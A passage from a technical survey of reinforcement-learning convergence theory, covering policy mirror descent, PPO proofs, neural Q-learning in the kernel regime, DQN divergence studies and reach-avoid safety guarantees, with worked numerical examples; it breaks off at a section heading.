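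Liu, Li and Wei (2025), in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation*, review an earlier result that the gap for this method falls in proportion to 1/k with any constant step size, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. They prove the same rate for a version that applies only one Bellman update between policy changes instead of evaluating each policy fully. With a simulator, a variant with adaptive step sizes needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples to come within ε of optimal, a factor of 1/(1 − γ) fewer than earlier proofs required for the same family of methods. At γ = 0.99, this is still a million times the bound for Q-learning with a table, which has (1 − γ)⁴ in its denominator. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not show that Q-learning needs fewer samples.

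### Natural policy gradient with approximation error

*Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) analyses the natural policy gradient with the contraction argument used for value-based methods. After several updates from zero, θ is the sum of all past Q-functions, each multiplied by its step size. Dividing θ by the total of the step sizes gives a weighted average, Q̄, and the policy is a softmax of Q̄ with a temperature of one over that total. Ordinary policy iteration acts greedily on the latest Q-function. The natural policy gradient smooths this twice, because it averages over past Q-functions and replaces the greedy choice with a softmax.

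Let β be the weight of the newest Q-function in the average. If the step sizes grow geometrically, β stays constant and the temperature falls towards zero. With β = 1/2, the step size doubles at every update after the second. A program can avoid enormous numbers by storing Q̄ and the temperature instead of θ.

With exact Q-functions, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, and the gap shrinks by a fixed factor at each update. With linear features, the method fits each Q-function by least squares. If every fit is within ε of the true Q-function for every state-action pair, Nanda and Chen prove that

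gap after k updates ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)β)ᵏ⁻¹ (γ × initial gap + 1) + 2ε/(β(1 − γ)²).

Only the first term vanishes as training continues. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 1/2, it falls from at most 100 to 1 after 920 updates. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 400, four times the largest possible return. The corresponding bound for approximate policy iteration was 198. Smoothing therefore roughly doubles the worst-case effect of approximation errors here, because β is in the denominator. Each update can also make the policy worse, by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98.

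Nanda and Chen call their result distribution-free because it contains no coverage ratio like D. But the coverage problem remains in ε, the largest error anywhere in any round, which a least-squares fit does not control. Their analysis also assumes that the program can compute each policy's Q-function, or its best linear fit, without sampling, and they leave the sampled case open.

### Policies that share parameters

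To see what shared parameters change, suppose the operator has a single parameter x, which is both the probability of running a good machine and the probability of repairing a worn one. Setting x = 1 still gives the optimal policy. Suppose also that half the runs start in each state, so that coverage isn't a problem.

| x | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 4.11 |
| 1 | 6.55 |

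If x starts below about 0.05, gradient ascent lowers it towards 0. A small increase in x helps when the machine is good but does more harm when it is worn, and the operator can't change one probability without changing the other. With a full table, the operator would first learn to run good machines and then to repair worn ones.

To rule out such traps, most proofs for parametric policies impose a closure condition: each update within the policy class must be close to the update that an unrestricted policy would make. This rarely holds in a large problem. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, replace closure with a weaker condition, variational gradient dominance. For every policy π in the class, it requires

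gap to the best policy in the class ≤ C × max ⟨∇J(π), π′ − π⟩ + ε_vgd,

where π′ must also belong to the class. This is gradient domination with a general constant and an allowance for error. Closure generally implies the new condition, but the reverse is false. Sherman and colleagues give a small problem in which their theorem proves convergence to the best policy in the class, while the older theory allows a final loss of more than ten times the largest possible return.

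The theorem covers policy mirror descent. Each update of this method improves the estimated return in the states that the current policy visits, minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. The natural policy gradient for a table is a special case. The largest possible distance between two policies affects the rate of convergence. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in each of S states, the ordinary squared distance between them is 2S. Sherman and colleagues weight each state by how often the current policy visits it, and the squared distance becomes 2 however many states there are. The resulting rate does not depend on S:

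C² A^(3/2)/((1 − γ)³ k^(2/3)) + statistical error + ε_vgd,

where A is now the number of actions, and the first term omits a numerical constant. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the first term falls below 10 after about 150 million updates. The statistical error has a multiplier that grows with k, so longer training also requires more accurate estimates.

The theorem also requires the policy class to be convex, meaning that it contains every state-by-state average of two of its policies. Classes represented by neural networks are generally not convex. The operator's one-parameter class is, but no small change in x improves the policy at x = 0, so ε_vgd must be at least 4.05, the full gap between that policy and the best one. A guarantee can therefore be independent of the number of states and still allow a poor final policy.

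In a second paper, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sherman, Koren and Mansour derive how many samples such methods need. They also prove a faster rate for conservative policy iteration, but that method must keep every past policy in memory, which is impractical if each is a large network. They estimated the constants of the dominance condition in several standard environments and found them reasonable compared with those of the older conditions.

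### Trust regions and PPO's clipped objective

An agent needs fresh data after every policy gradient update, because the theorem averages over the current policy's own experience. To reuse data from an older policy π_old, one can weight each recorded action by the probability ratio

r = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

and maximise the average of r × Â, where Â is the estimated advantage under π_old. This surrogate objective accounts for changes in the actions but not for changes in the states that the agent visits. It is therefore reliable only near π_old.

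In 2015, Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Their theorem bounds the difference between the true return and the surrogate's prediction by 4γA_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state, where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. With γ = 0.99, A_max = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 396, more than the largest possible return of 100. The practical algorithm limits the average divergence to about 0.01, so the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm's updates improve the policy.

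PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the constrained problem. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the current policy, π_old, and record a batch of experience.
2. Use the critic to estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
3. Shuffle the batch, split it into minibatches, and take a gradient step on each. Repeat this for several passes, called epochs.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

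The gradient steps maximise the average of

min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where ε is now the clipping range, often 0.2, and the clip function moves any r outside the range to the nearest end of it. Every ratio is 1 at first, so the first step follows the ordinary policy gradient. If an action has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.5, later steps raise the probability until it reaches 0.6. The ratio is then 1.2, the clipped term takes over, and the gradient for that sample becomes zero. For a negative advantage, the same happens at 0.4. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it.

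For the coin-tossing operator, running has a positive advantage in both states. With small steps and accurate advantages, one cycle raises the probability of running to 0.6 in both states, and the value of a good machine rises from 4.27 to 4.89. Clipping also limits how fast a rare action can become more likely. If an action starts with a probability of 1%, the clipped objective stops rewarding increases in the first batch once the probability reaches 1.2%. If no step overshoots the clipping limit, the action needs at least 22 batches to reach 50%.

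PPO's clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can change. A sample whose probability ratio is outside the clipping range stops contributing to the gradient, but other samples still change the same network's weights and can push that ratio further out.

### What the 2026 proofs cover

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO as gradient ascent with reused data rather than relying on its connection to trust regions. The first step of each cycle uses an unbiased gradient if the advantages are exact. Later steps are biased, but the paper's theorem bounds the bias by a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the agent collected the data. This helps explain why reuse can work. If the learning rate is smaller than it needs to be, several slightly biased steps make more progress than a single accurate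 one, without requiring new data.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic's learning in the analysis. The actor's updates change the critic's target values, while the critic's errors distort the actor's updates. The theorem requires this feedback to be sufficiently weak, which generally means that the critic must learn fast enough relative to the actor.

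| | Döring and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reused data | Several passes, with reshuffling | Several updates, sampling from the batch with replacement |
| Critic | Not analysed; its bias has a fixed limit | Learns from observed returns during training |
| Clipping | Drops every sample with a ratio outside the range | PPO's own rule |
| Result | A small gradient at the best epoch start | A small average gradient and critic error |
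| Errors that remain | Sampling error in each batch, critic bias | Finite batches, drift from π_old, clipping |

Both papers prove convergence towards a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, up to the errors in the last row, but neither proves that the policy there is optimal. For example, if x for the operator with one parameter is a softmax probability, the gradient tends to zero as x approaches 0, where the average return is 2.50 instead of 6.55. The guarantee of Döring and colleagues also applies only to the policy at the epoch start with the smallest expected gradient, which may not be the final policy.

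The remaining errors can be large. In Döring and colleagues' bound on the squared gradient, the critic's bias contributes 12T²Π²δ², where T is the episode length, Π bounds the size of ∇log π, and δ bounds the bias of the advantage estimates. With T = 1,000, Π = 1 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1,200, so the theorem cannot guarantee a gradient smaller than about 35. They write that "all appearing constants are huge" and recommend reading the result for its structure.

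Su and colleagues divide the return by the episode length, so if advantages and ∇log π are at most 1 in size, the squared gradient cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 steps per episode, a clipping range of 0.2 and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the drift and clipping terms alone raise their bound on the squared gradient to about 350. Bringing those two terms down to 1 would require a divergence below 0.00003. Narrowing the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 more than triples the clipping term, because more samples then lose their gradient at the same divergence.

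Su and colleagues also give a schedule of smaller steps, larger batches and tighter limits under which all the errors shrink. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 3,000 times as many trajectories. The theorem assumes that every action keeps a minimum probability and that the critic can represent the true values. They state that their guarantees don't cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks.

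Some earlier proofs show that more restricted versions of PPO reach a global optimum. Huang and colleagues published one in 2024 for a method that Su and colleagues describe as computing each new policy by mirror descent and then fitting a neural network to it. Döring and colleagues point to another recent proof in which the action probabilities stay bounded away from zero, which restores gradient domination. This proof does not cover reshuffled, reused data.

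### How closely practical updates follow the theory

Researchers compared PPO with its theory well before these proofs. In 2020, Ilyas and colleagues found that gradient estimates from separate batches of the usual size were often poorly aligned, and that critics fitted their training targets much better than the true values. In the same year, Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to implementation details, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. In 2024, Moalla and colleagues reported that a PPO network's internal features can deteriorate during training until clipping no longer keeps the policy close to π_old and performance collapses.

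Standard code also departs from the formulas. Döring and colleagues note that most implementations omit the factor γᵗ from the policy gradient. They also found a discrepancy in generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of computing Â. It averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights proportional to powers of a number λ. When an episode ends, the standard formula gives all the weight of the missing longer estimates to the longest available one. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight instead of about 3%. Spreading the missing estimates' weight over all the available ones made PPO learn substantially faster on the Lunar Lander task, averaged over 20 runs with default settings.

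Su and colleagues tested how clipping and the critic interact on a chain of eight steps. No sample reached the clipping limits with 16 updates per batch, but with 64, the critic's errors changed which samples were clipped. The resulting distortion was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one. They present these experiments as checks on the mechanisms because they did not verify that the chain meets the theorem's conditions.

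Language-model training is even further from those conditions. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some token always has a probability of 0.00001 or less. Unless one can prove a tighter bound on the ratios, the theorem's finite-batch term contains the square of 100,000, or 10 billion. That term shrinks only when the batch is large compared with the number of possible trajectories, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The version of the theorem for tables replaces this number with the number of states, but that number is also huge here because every different beginning of a response is a separate state.

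Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Döring and colleagues leave GRPO to future work. Experiments from 2025 show that GRPO's clipping rule also matters in practice. The developers of DAPO, another variant, found that the usual clipping range limited how much the probability of unlikely tokens could rise and made the model's outputs too uniform, so they raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8. Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the ratios for single tokens with one ratio for the whole response. Their method clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, so the share of clipped tokens is a poor measure of how well training is going.

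Even the first update after collecting data may not be on-policy. Yao and colleagues reported in 2025 that the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token, even when both use the same weights. The training program then computes the ratio as exactly 1, although a slightly different policy produced the data.

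## Do the theorems about neural networks describe the networks people train?

Several theorems prove that value-based learning converges with a neural network, but they apply to networks so wide that training hardly changes their features. Training does change the features of ordinary-sized networks, which usually need target networks, replay or normalisation to remain stable. Some of these techniques have proofs for simplified algorithms, but a stable network can still produce a poor policy.

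### How width makes a network almost linear

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, where m is the width:

Q(x) = (1/√m) Σ bᵣ max(0, Wᵣ·x), with the sum running over neurons r.

The input x is a unit vector that describes a state and an action. Each neuron has a weight vector Wᵣ, which starts out random, and an output sign bᵣ of +1 or −1, which stays fixed. A neuron is active when Wᵣ·x is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. If training never changed which neurons are active for which inputs, Q would be a linear function of the weights.

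In a wide network, this is nearly true. Suppose training moves the weights a total distance of B = 1, spread evenly over the neurons. The squared distances sum to B², so each neuron's weight vector moves by 1/√m, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. If the input has four components, Wᵣ·x starts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only about 1.6% of the neurons start close enough to zero to switch on or off. Quadrupling the width halves that share. But the output can still change by about 0.7 at any width, because thousands of tiny changes add up.

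A very wide network can therefore fit its targets while behaving like a linear model with fixed random features. Researchers call this the kernel regime. The dot products of the features form the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### Rates for neural temporal-difference learning

Linear TD converges on on-policy data because the Bellman operator and the projection contract in the same norm. Cai and colleagues apply this argument to the linear model and then bound the error from treating the network as linear. If each of T updates uses the exact average over the data, the mean squared distance from the linear model's solution is at most

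16B²/((1 − γ)²T) + terms of order B³/m^(1/2) and B^(5/2)/m^(1/4).

With sampled updates, the first term falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T. The linear model's solution is itself at most 1/(1 − γ) times as far from the true Q-function as the best function in its class. The proof relies on the following conditions:

- The samples are independent draws from the long-run distribution of the policy under evaluation. (An appendix extends the proof to a continuous run.)
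- If an update takes the weights further than B from their starting point, a projection step moves them back to that distance.
- The final network uses the average of the weights over all updates.
- The inputs do not concentrate in any direction. This excludes any problem in which a single state-action pair has a positive probability, such as the factory machine.

Large values require a large B. At γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 give values of up to 100, and moving the weights by B changes the output by at most about 0.7B, so B has to be about 141. Ignoring constants, the last error term then falls to 1 only when the network has about 3 × 10²¹ neurons. Rescaling the rewards so that no value exceeds 1 reduces this to about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the same relative accuracy. The bound may be very pessimistic, but it guarantees nothing about networks small enough to fit on a computer.

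### Extensions to Q-learning and DQN

Cai and colleagues need a further condition for Q-learning. For any two settings of the weights, the mean squared difference between the resulting Q-values on the data must exceed γ² times that between the maximum Q-values. They call this assumption strong, but they knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) allows any number of layers and data from one continuous run. The average squared error over training is at most the sum of a term of about 1/√T, a term of about m^(−1/6), and the squared approximation error times 3/(1 − γ)². That multiplier is 30,000 at γ = 0.99. The agent has to follow one fixed policy throughout, so the theorem does not cover data that shift as the agent improves.

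They also assume a version of the condition that Melo and colleagues used for linear features, without its factor of 2. Widening the network does not make this condition easier to meet, because a network wide enough to fit any values at finitely many state-action pairs is as flexible as a table. For such a network, each action must have a probability above γ² in every state in the data, so with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, γ must be below 0.24. As in the linear case, the condition is far from necessary.

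The kernel regime requires even wider networks when the agent has to explore. *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022) cites a regret guarantee that needs a width of order T¹³, where T is the number of episodes. Doubling the number of episodes then requires a network 8,192 times wider.

Their own analysis of a DQN-like algorithm works outside the kernel regime. If two-layer networks can approximate the relevant functions efficiently, a width of order √T is enough for the average regret per episode to go to zero as the number of episodes T grows. For a million episodes that is about 1,000 neurons, a realistic size. But the algorithm fits a new network in every episode, and the proof assumes that each fit reaches the exact minimum of its regression loss and that samples from the replay buffer are independent.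 DQN takes gradient steps on one network, so the theorem does not show whether its training would find the networks the proof assumes.

### Halving the error with a network 256 times wider

The cost of width is easiest to see in Xu and colleagues (2021), in *CRPO*. Their agent has to maximise reward while keeping certain expected costs within limits. At each update, the algorithm improves the reward if the estimated costs are acceptable, and otherwise reduces one of the excessive costs. With neural networks for both the policy and the critics, its loss relative to the best policy within the limits is at most of order

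1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The critic's squared error falls as m^(−1/4), so its error falls as m^(−1/8). Halving the second term takes a network 2⁸ = 256 times wider, and reducing it tenfold takes one 100 million times wider. The theorem also allows costs to exceed their limits by a tolerance that contains a term proportional to m/√T. To keep that term constant, a network 256 times wider needs 65,536 times as many updates.

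At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of m^(−1/8) is 100,000. For 128 neurons, the second term is about 55,000, although no policy's discounted return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. Reducing the term to 10 would take about 10³² neurons. Xu and colleagues' experiments used two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, while the theorem covers networks with only one. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the algorithm kept to its cost limits on both test tasks, cart-pole and acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm).

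### What fixed features leave out

Real networks have an advantage over linear models because they can learn features suited to the task. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes that networks in the kernel regime behave essentially as linear models, without meaningful feature learning. According to results that Liu, Viano and Cevher cite, learning a single neuron to within ε in this regime takes on the order of ε⁻ᵈ samples, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ samples. We can therefore infer little from a proof for fixed features about tasks that practical networks solve because they can change their features.

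Learned features can also remove instability. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, give an example based on the two states with features 1 and 2. The single parameter w diverges even when both states are sampled equally often. When they add a learnable offset u, so that the values are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values first grow enormously but then return to the correct value of zero.

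The recovery happens because the updates raise u as well as w. At γ = 0.99, once u reaches about 47.5, the value of state 2 is only 2% higher than that of state 1. Raising w then no longer raises the target faster than the estimate, so w starts to fall. No theorem for fixed features could predict this, since learning with the original features diverges on the same data.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) brings the kernel theory closer to DQN's procedure. Its formula describes how an infinitely wide network's values change when the training batches vary and the targets come from a frozen copy of the network. In tests on a deterministic grid, the resulting model learned stably and adapted as new data arrived. But the derivation assumes a deterministic environment and a kernel that never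 changes, so it doesn't include feature learning.

Practical training also rarely includes the projection step that these proofs use to keep the weights bounded. The theorems therefore do not show that an ordinary network's weights would stay bounded without it.

### How often DQN's values become impossible

Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested how often DQN diverges in practice. They trained 336 variants three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value, so they counted any larger estimate as "soft divergence".

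No run diverged without limit. Estimates frequently rose above a million but typically fell below 100 again later. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs that computed their targets from the current network. The rate fell to 33% when a second network chose the action in the target and the current network supplied its value. This separation reduces overestimation, because a maximum over noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high. The most stable variants took the values in their targets from a separate target network.

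Waiting up to ten steps before bootstrapping reduced how often soft divergence occurred, and sampling transitions with large errors more frequently increased it. Larger networks were less stable, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to be more stable because a more flexible network should behave more like a table. This result is consistent with the wide-network theorems, which hold when the scale and step size are chosen so that each neuron's weights barely change, but it shows that adding neurons to an ordinary DQN will not make those theorems apply.

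This study measured the stability of the value estimates, not their accuracy. An estimate of 90 for an action whose true value is 5 counts as stable, but an agent that relies on it may choose badly. The runs were also short, at about 20 million frames each.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the tangent kernel of ordinary networks to study when a DQN update is a contraction in the maximum norm. The kernel measures how much an update at one state-action pair changes the estimate at another. For small steps, the update is a contraction to a first approximation if all unintended changes to an estimate, weighted by how often the other pairs occur in the data, add up to less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the intended change. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.5%, so the condition holds only if the network hardly generalises. The tabular argument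 therefore can't explain why DQN usually remains stable. Achiam and colleagues also used their analysis to design a Q-learning algorithm that trained stably on simulated robots without a target network.

### Target networks and replay

The 2015 paper that introduced DQN includes a test on five games in which its developers removed the replay buffer, the target network or both. They reported these scores for two of the games:

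| | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and target network | 317 | 2,894 |
| Replay only | 241 | 823 |
| Target network only | 10 | 1,003 |
| Neither | 3 | 276 |

Both devices help, though on Breakout replay helps far more than the other. The scores show that the devices improve the policy, but not whether they do so by preventing divergence. Replay also lets the network learn from each transition several times, which could itself improve the policy.

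A variation on the two-state example separates some of these effects. Suppose we add a constant feature, so that the states have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1). Two parameters can represent any pair of values, so there is no approximation error. With data weights of 0.99 and 0.01, γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and average updates, the results are:

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Values grow by about 10% per update |
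| Uniform replay of the same data | The average update is the same, so the values still diverge |
| Target network with at least 800 updates between refreshes | Values converge to the correct ones |
| Weight penalty η above 0.96 | Values converge, but in general to the wrong ones |
| Dividing each feature vector by its length | Values converge to the correct ones |

While the target network is frozen, training is ordinary regression, and fitting each target completely would amount to value iteration, as in Baird's example. If the target network is refreshed too early, the trained network has mostly fitted state 1, and the unwanted change to state 2 enters the next target. The original DQN waited 10,000 updates between refreshes. With only the features 1 and 2, even complete fits diverged, because one parameter cannot fit both targets.

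A target network therefore works best when the function has enough parameters to fit its targets. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Che and colleagues for linear networks with more parameters than the data require. It shows that, under mild assumptions, TD with periodic target updates converges to an optimal solution on a fixed dataset. DQN uses the same kind of updates, but the proof does not cover deep networks. It also guarantees only a good fit to the dataset, which may omit states that a better policy would visit.

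Target networks may not need to be complete copies. Vincent and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing the target network reduced performance, but that keeping a frozen copy of only the last layer recovered much of the lost performance.

The evidence on replay is more mixed. Fedus and colleagues found in 2020 that a larger buffer greatly improved performance on some tasks and made no difference on others. They recommended increasing the buffer's capacity, keeping its data recent, and using multi-step returns. The usual multi-step returns ignore that an older policy chose the intermediate actions, so they are theoretically wrong for the current policy. Using them can still improve the policy, even though it weakens the guarantee.

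### Layer normalisation and Q-learning without a target network

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, which fixes the length of the output vector. The last row of the table above shows why length matters. Before the division, an update at state 1 raises the value of state 2 by 1.5 times as much as that of state 1. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is never more than 1, so after the division, an update can't raise another state's value by more than it raises its own, and the target can't rise faster than the estimate. Convergence is slow, with the error eventually halving about every 42,000 updates, but a table of state values would take about 69,000 on the same data.

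A similar argument limits the last layer of a deep network. Let w be its weights and suppose its inputs have a length of at most 1, so that no estimate can exceed ‖w‖ in size. If the current estimate is u and the next one is u′, bootstrapping changes ‖w‖² at a rate proportional to

u(γu′ − u) ≤ γ²u′²/4 ≤ γ²‖w‖²/4.

A weight penalty η above γ²/4, which is 0.245 at γ = 0.99, outweighs this for any data. With small steps, the weights then stay bounded even if the target contains a maximum over actions and the earlier layers keep changing. But such a large penalty also prevents accurate estimates. With η = 0.5 and rewards of up to 1, the estimates eventually stay below about 3.9, even if the true values are 100. People usually train networks with much smaller penalties or none, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

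*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives what it calls the first proof that regularisation such as layer normalisation can make TD converge, even with off-policy data, without a target network or replay buffer. It also introduces the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which uses neither. PQN was competitive on Atari games with Rainbow, a DQN that combines several improvements, and was up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN.

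These results do not isolate the effect of normalisation, because PQN also weakens two parts of the deadly triad, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. As *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains, PQN replaces one-step targets with λ-returns, which average over returns of different lengths and so rely less on bootstrapping. It also collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once, so its data are closer to on-policy than those in a replay buffer.

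*Hadamax Encoding* also shows that stable training can still produce policies far from the best the same algorithm could learn. PQN had not diverged without a target network, but *Hadamax Encoding* reported an 80% gain in performance on Atari after changing the part of the network that processes images and keeping PQN's algorithm and settings.

Normalisation can also change the effect of network size. In 2025, Lee and colleagues described SimbaV2, which keeps the network's weights and features at a fixed length. Its performance on continuous control tasks kept improving as the networks grew, whereas larger networks were less stable in the 2018 study. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

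### Loss of plasticity

A network can remain stable and still stop improving because it has become worse at learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of an agent's network to random weights while keeping its replay buffer, and the agent often ended up performing better. The buffer already contained the data needed to improve, but the old network had not been able to learn from it.

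PPO has the same problem, although it does not use Q-learning. Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that PPO's performance on a simulated walking robot could rise and then fall during long training, even when the task stayed the same. Penalising large weights reduced the decline, as did resetting a few little-used neurons at a time. Regularisation here preserved the ability to learn rather than preventing the estimates from diverging.

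*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, although the data and targets have since changed. It attributes loss of plasticity to two mechanisms. The tangent kernel loses rank, which makes it harder for the network to change its outputs at different inputs independently. The gradients also shrink, partly because the newest batch supplies only 1/k of the samples when training draws uniformly from a buffer of k equal-sized batches. The paper proposes sample weight decay as a remedy and reports that it works with different algorithms.

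In the kernel regime, a network cannot lose plasticity through a change in its features, because the kernel stays constant and the network learns as easily at the end of training as at the start. Loss of plasticity is therefore direct evidence that practical networks leave that regime. Feature learning lets these networks solve tasks that they could not solve with fixed features, but the features can also deteriorate.

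The choice of policy also affects how the network learns. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with Gaussian policies, which add random noise of standard deviation σ to each action, and finds that σ significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. One possible reason is that the typical size of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean action is proportional to 1/σ. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the agent explore less, but it also makes that gradient ten times larger.

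## What remains of a proof that learning starts safe and relaxes later?

Some convergence theorems establish the direction of the errors during learning as well as their eventual disappearance. For a vehicle that must reach a target without crashing, a low discount factor gives a set of safe starting states that is too small, and the set grows towards the true one as the discount factor rises. Learning can therefore start cautious and relax later if the values are stored in a table, but a neural network can wrongly label unsafe states as safe during training. A low initial discount factor can still speed up the network's training, but any safety guarantee has to come from checking the trained policy.

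### Scoring a journey by its worst moment

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes such a task with two functions of the state s. The target margin l(s) is positive outside the target and zero or negative inside it. The failure margin g(s) is positive in the failure region and zero or negative elsewhere. Only the signs matter for the definition, and signed distances are a common choice for both functions.

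The reach-avoid set contains the states from which the vehicle can reach the target without first entering the failure region. A single control must do both, so a state doesn't qualify if one control reaches the target and only a different one avoids failure. The set does include states from which the vehicle reaches the target safely but is then bound to fail.

To score a journey, choose a moment to stop and take the larger of two numbers: the target margin at that moment and the highest failure margin so far. The journey's score is the lowest result that any stopping moment gives, and the value V(s) is the lowest score that any control can achieve from s. Lower values are better here, and V(s) ≤ 0 exactly when s is in the reach-avoid set. The value satisfies

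V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min_u V(s′) } },

where s′ is the next state under control u. The inner minimum is the choice between stopping now and continuing. The outer maximum ensures that later success cannot cancel a present failure.

This equation does not contract, because it has no discount factor. The maximum and minimum each return one of their inputs unchanged, so two guesses that differ by 0.5 at the next state can still differ by 0.5 after the update.

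The equation can also have false solutions. Suppose a car is stuck in a parking space outside the target, with l = 1 and g = −1. The equation becomes V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The true value is 1 because the car never reaches the target, but −0.5 is also a solution, which would count the stuck car as a success.

Hsu and colleagues solve both problems with a discounted version:

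V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min_u V(s′) } }.

The update works as if the journey ended immediately with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margins would count. Taking a maximum or minimum with the same fixed numbers cannot enlarge the difference between two value estimates, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. The update is therefore a contraction, and tabular Q-learning converges at any fixed γ below 1. For the stuck car, the equation becomes V = 1 − γ + γV, whose only solution is V = 1.

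The Q-learning rule printed in the paper has a maximum over next actions where this equation has a minimum. The minimum is correct, because a maximum would assume that the vehicle chooses its worst action from the next step on.

### A safe set that grows with the discount factor

In their main theorem, Hsu and colleagues prove that for every γ below 1, the set of states whose discounted value is zero or below lies inside the true reach-avoid set. Raising γ can add states to the first set but never remove any. As γ approaches 1, the gap between the two sets closes, provided that the true set has an interior and V is not flat along its boundary.

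The first term of the equation, max{l, g}, is never smaller than the second, because replacing l with min{l, …} can only lower the result. Raising γ moves weight from the larger term to the smaller one, which lowers the result of every update and therefore the solution.

Take a line of states 0 to 3 with target margins of −1, 1, 2 and 3. There are no obstacles, so g is too far below zero to matter. The vehicle moves one state towards 0 at each step and stays there once it arrives. It can reach the target from every state, and every true value is −1. The discounted values are:

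| State | γ = 0 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Enters the set at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | γ = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.98 | γ = 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.95 | γ = 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.61 | 0.54 | −0.17 | −0.91 | γ = 0.88 |

For example, state 1 has the value (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ, which reaches zero at γ = 0.5. States join the set in order of their distance from the target.

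Distant states need a discount factor very close to 1. If the line continues with margins of 4, 5 and so on, state 10 enters at about 0.984 and state 100 at about 0.9998. At 0.9998, the contraction argument guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error only after about 23,000 sweeps. The thresholds also depend on how the designer scales the margins. If the target margin at state 0 were −10 instead of −1, state 3 would enter at about 0.58, even though the task would be the same.

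### The theorem compares solutions, not estimates

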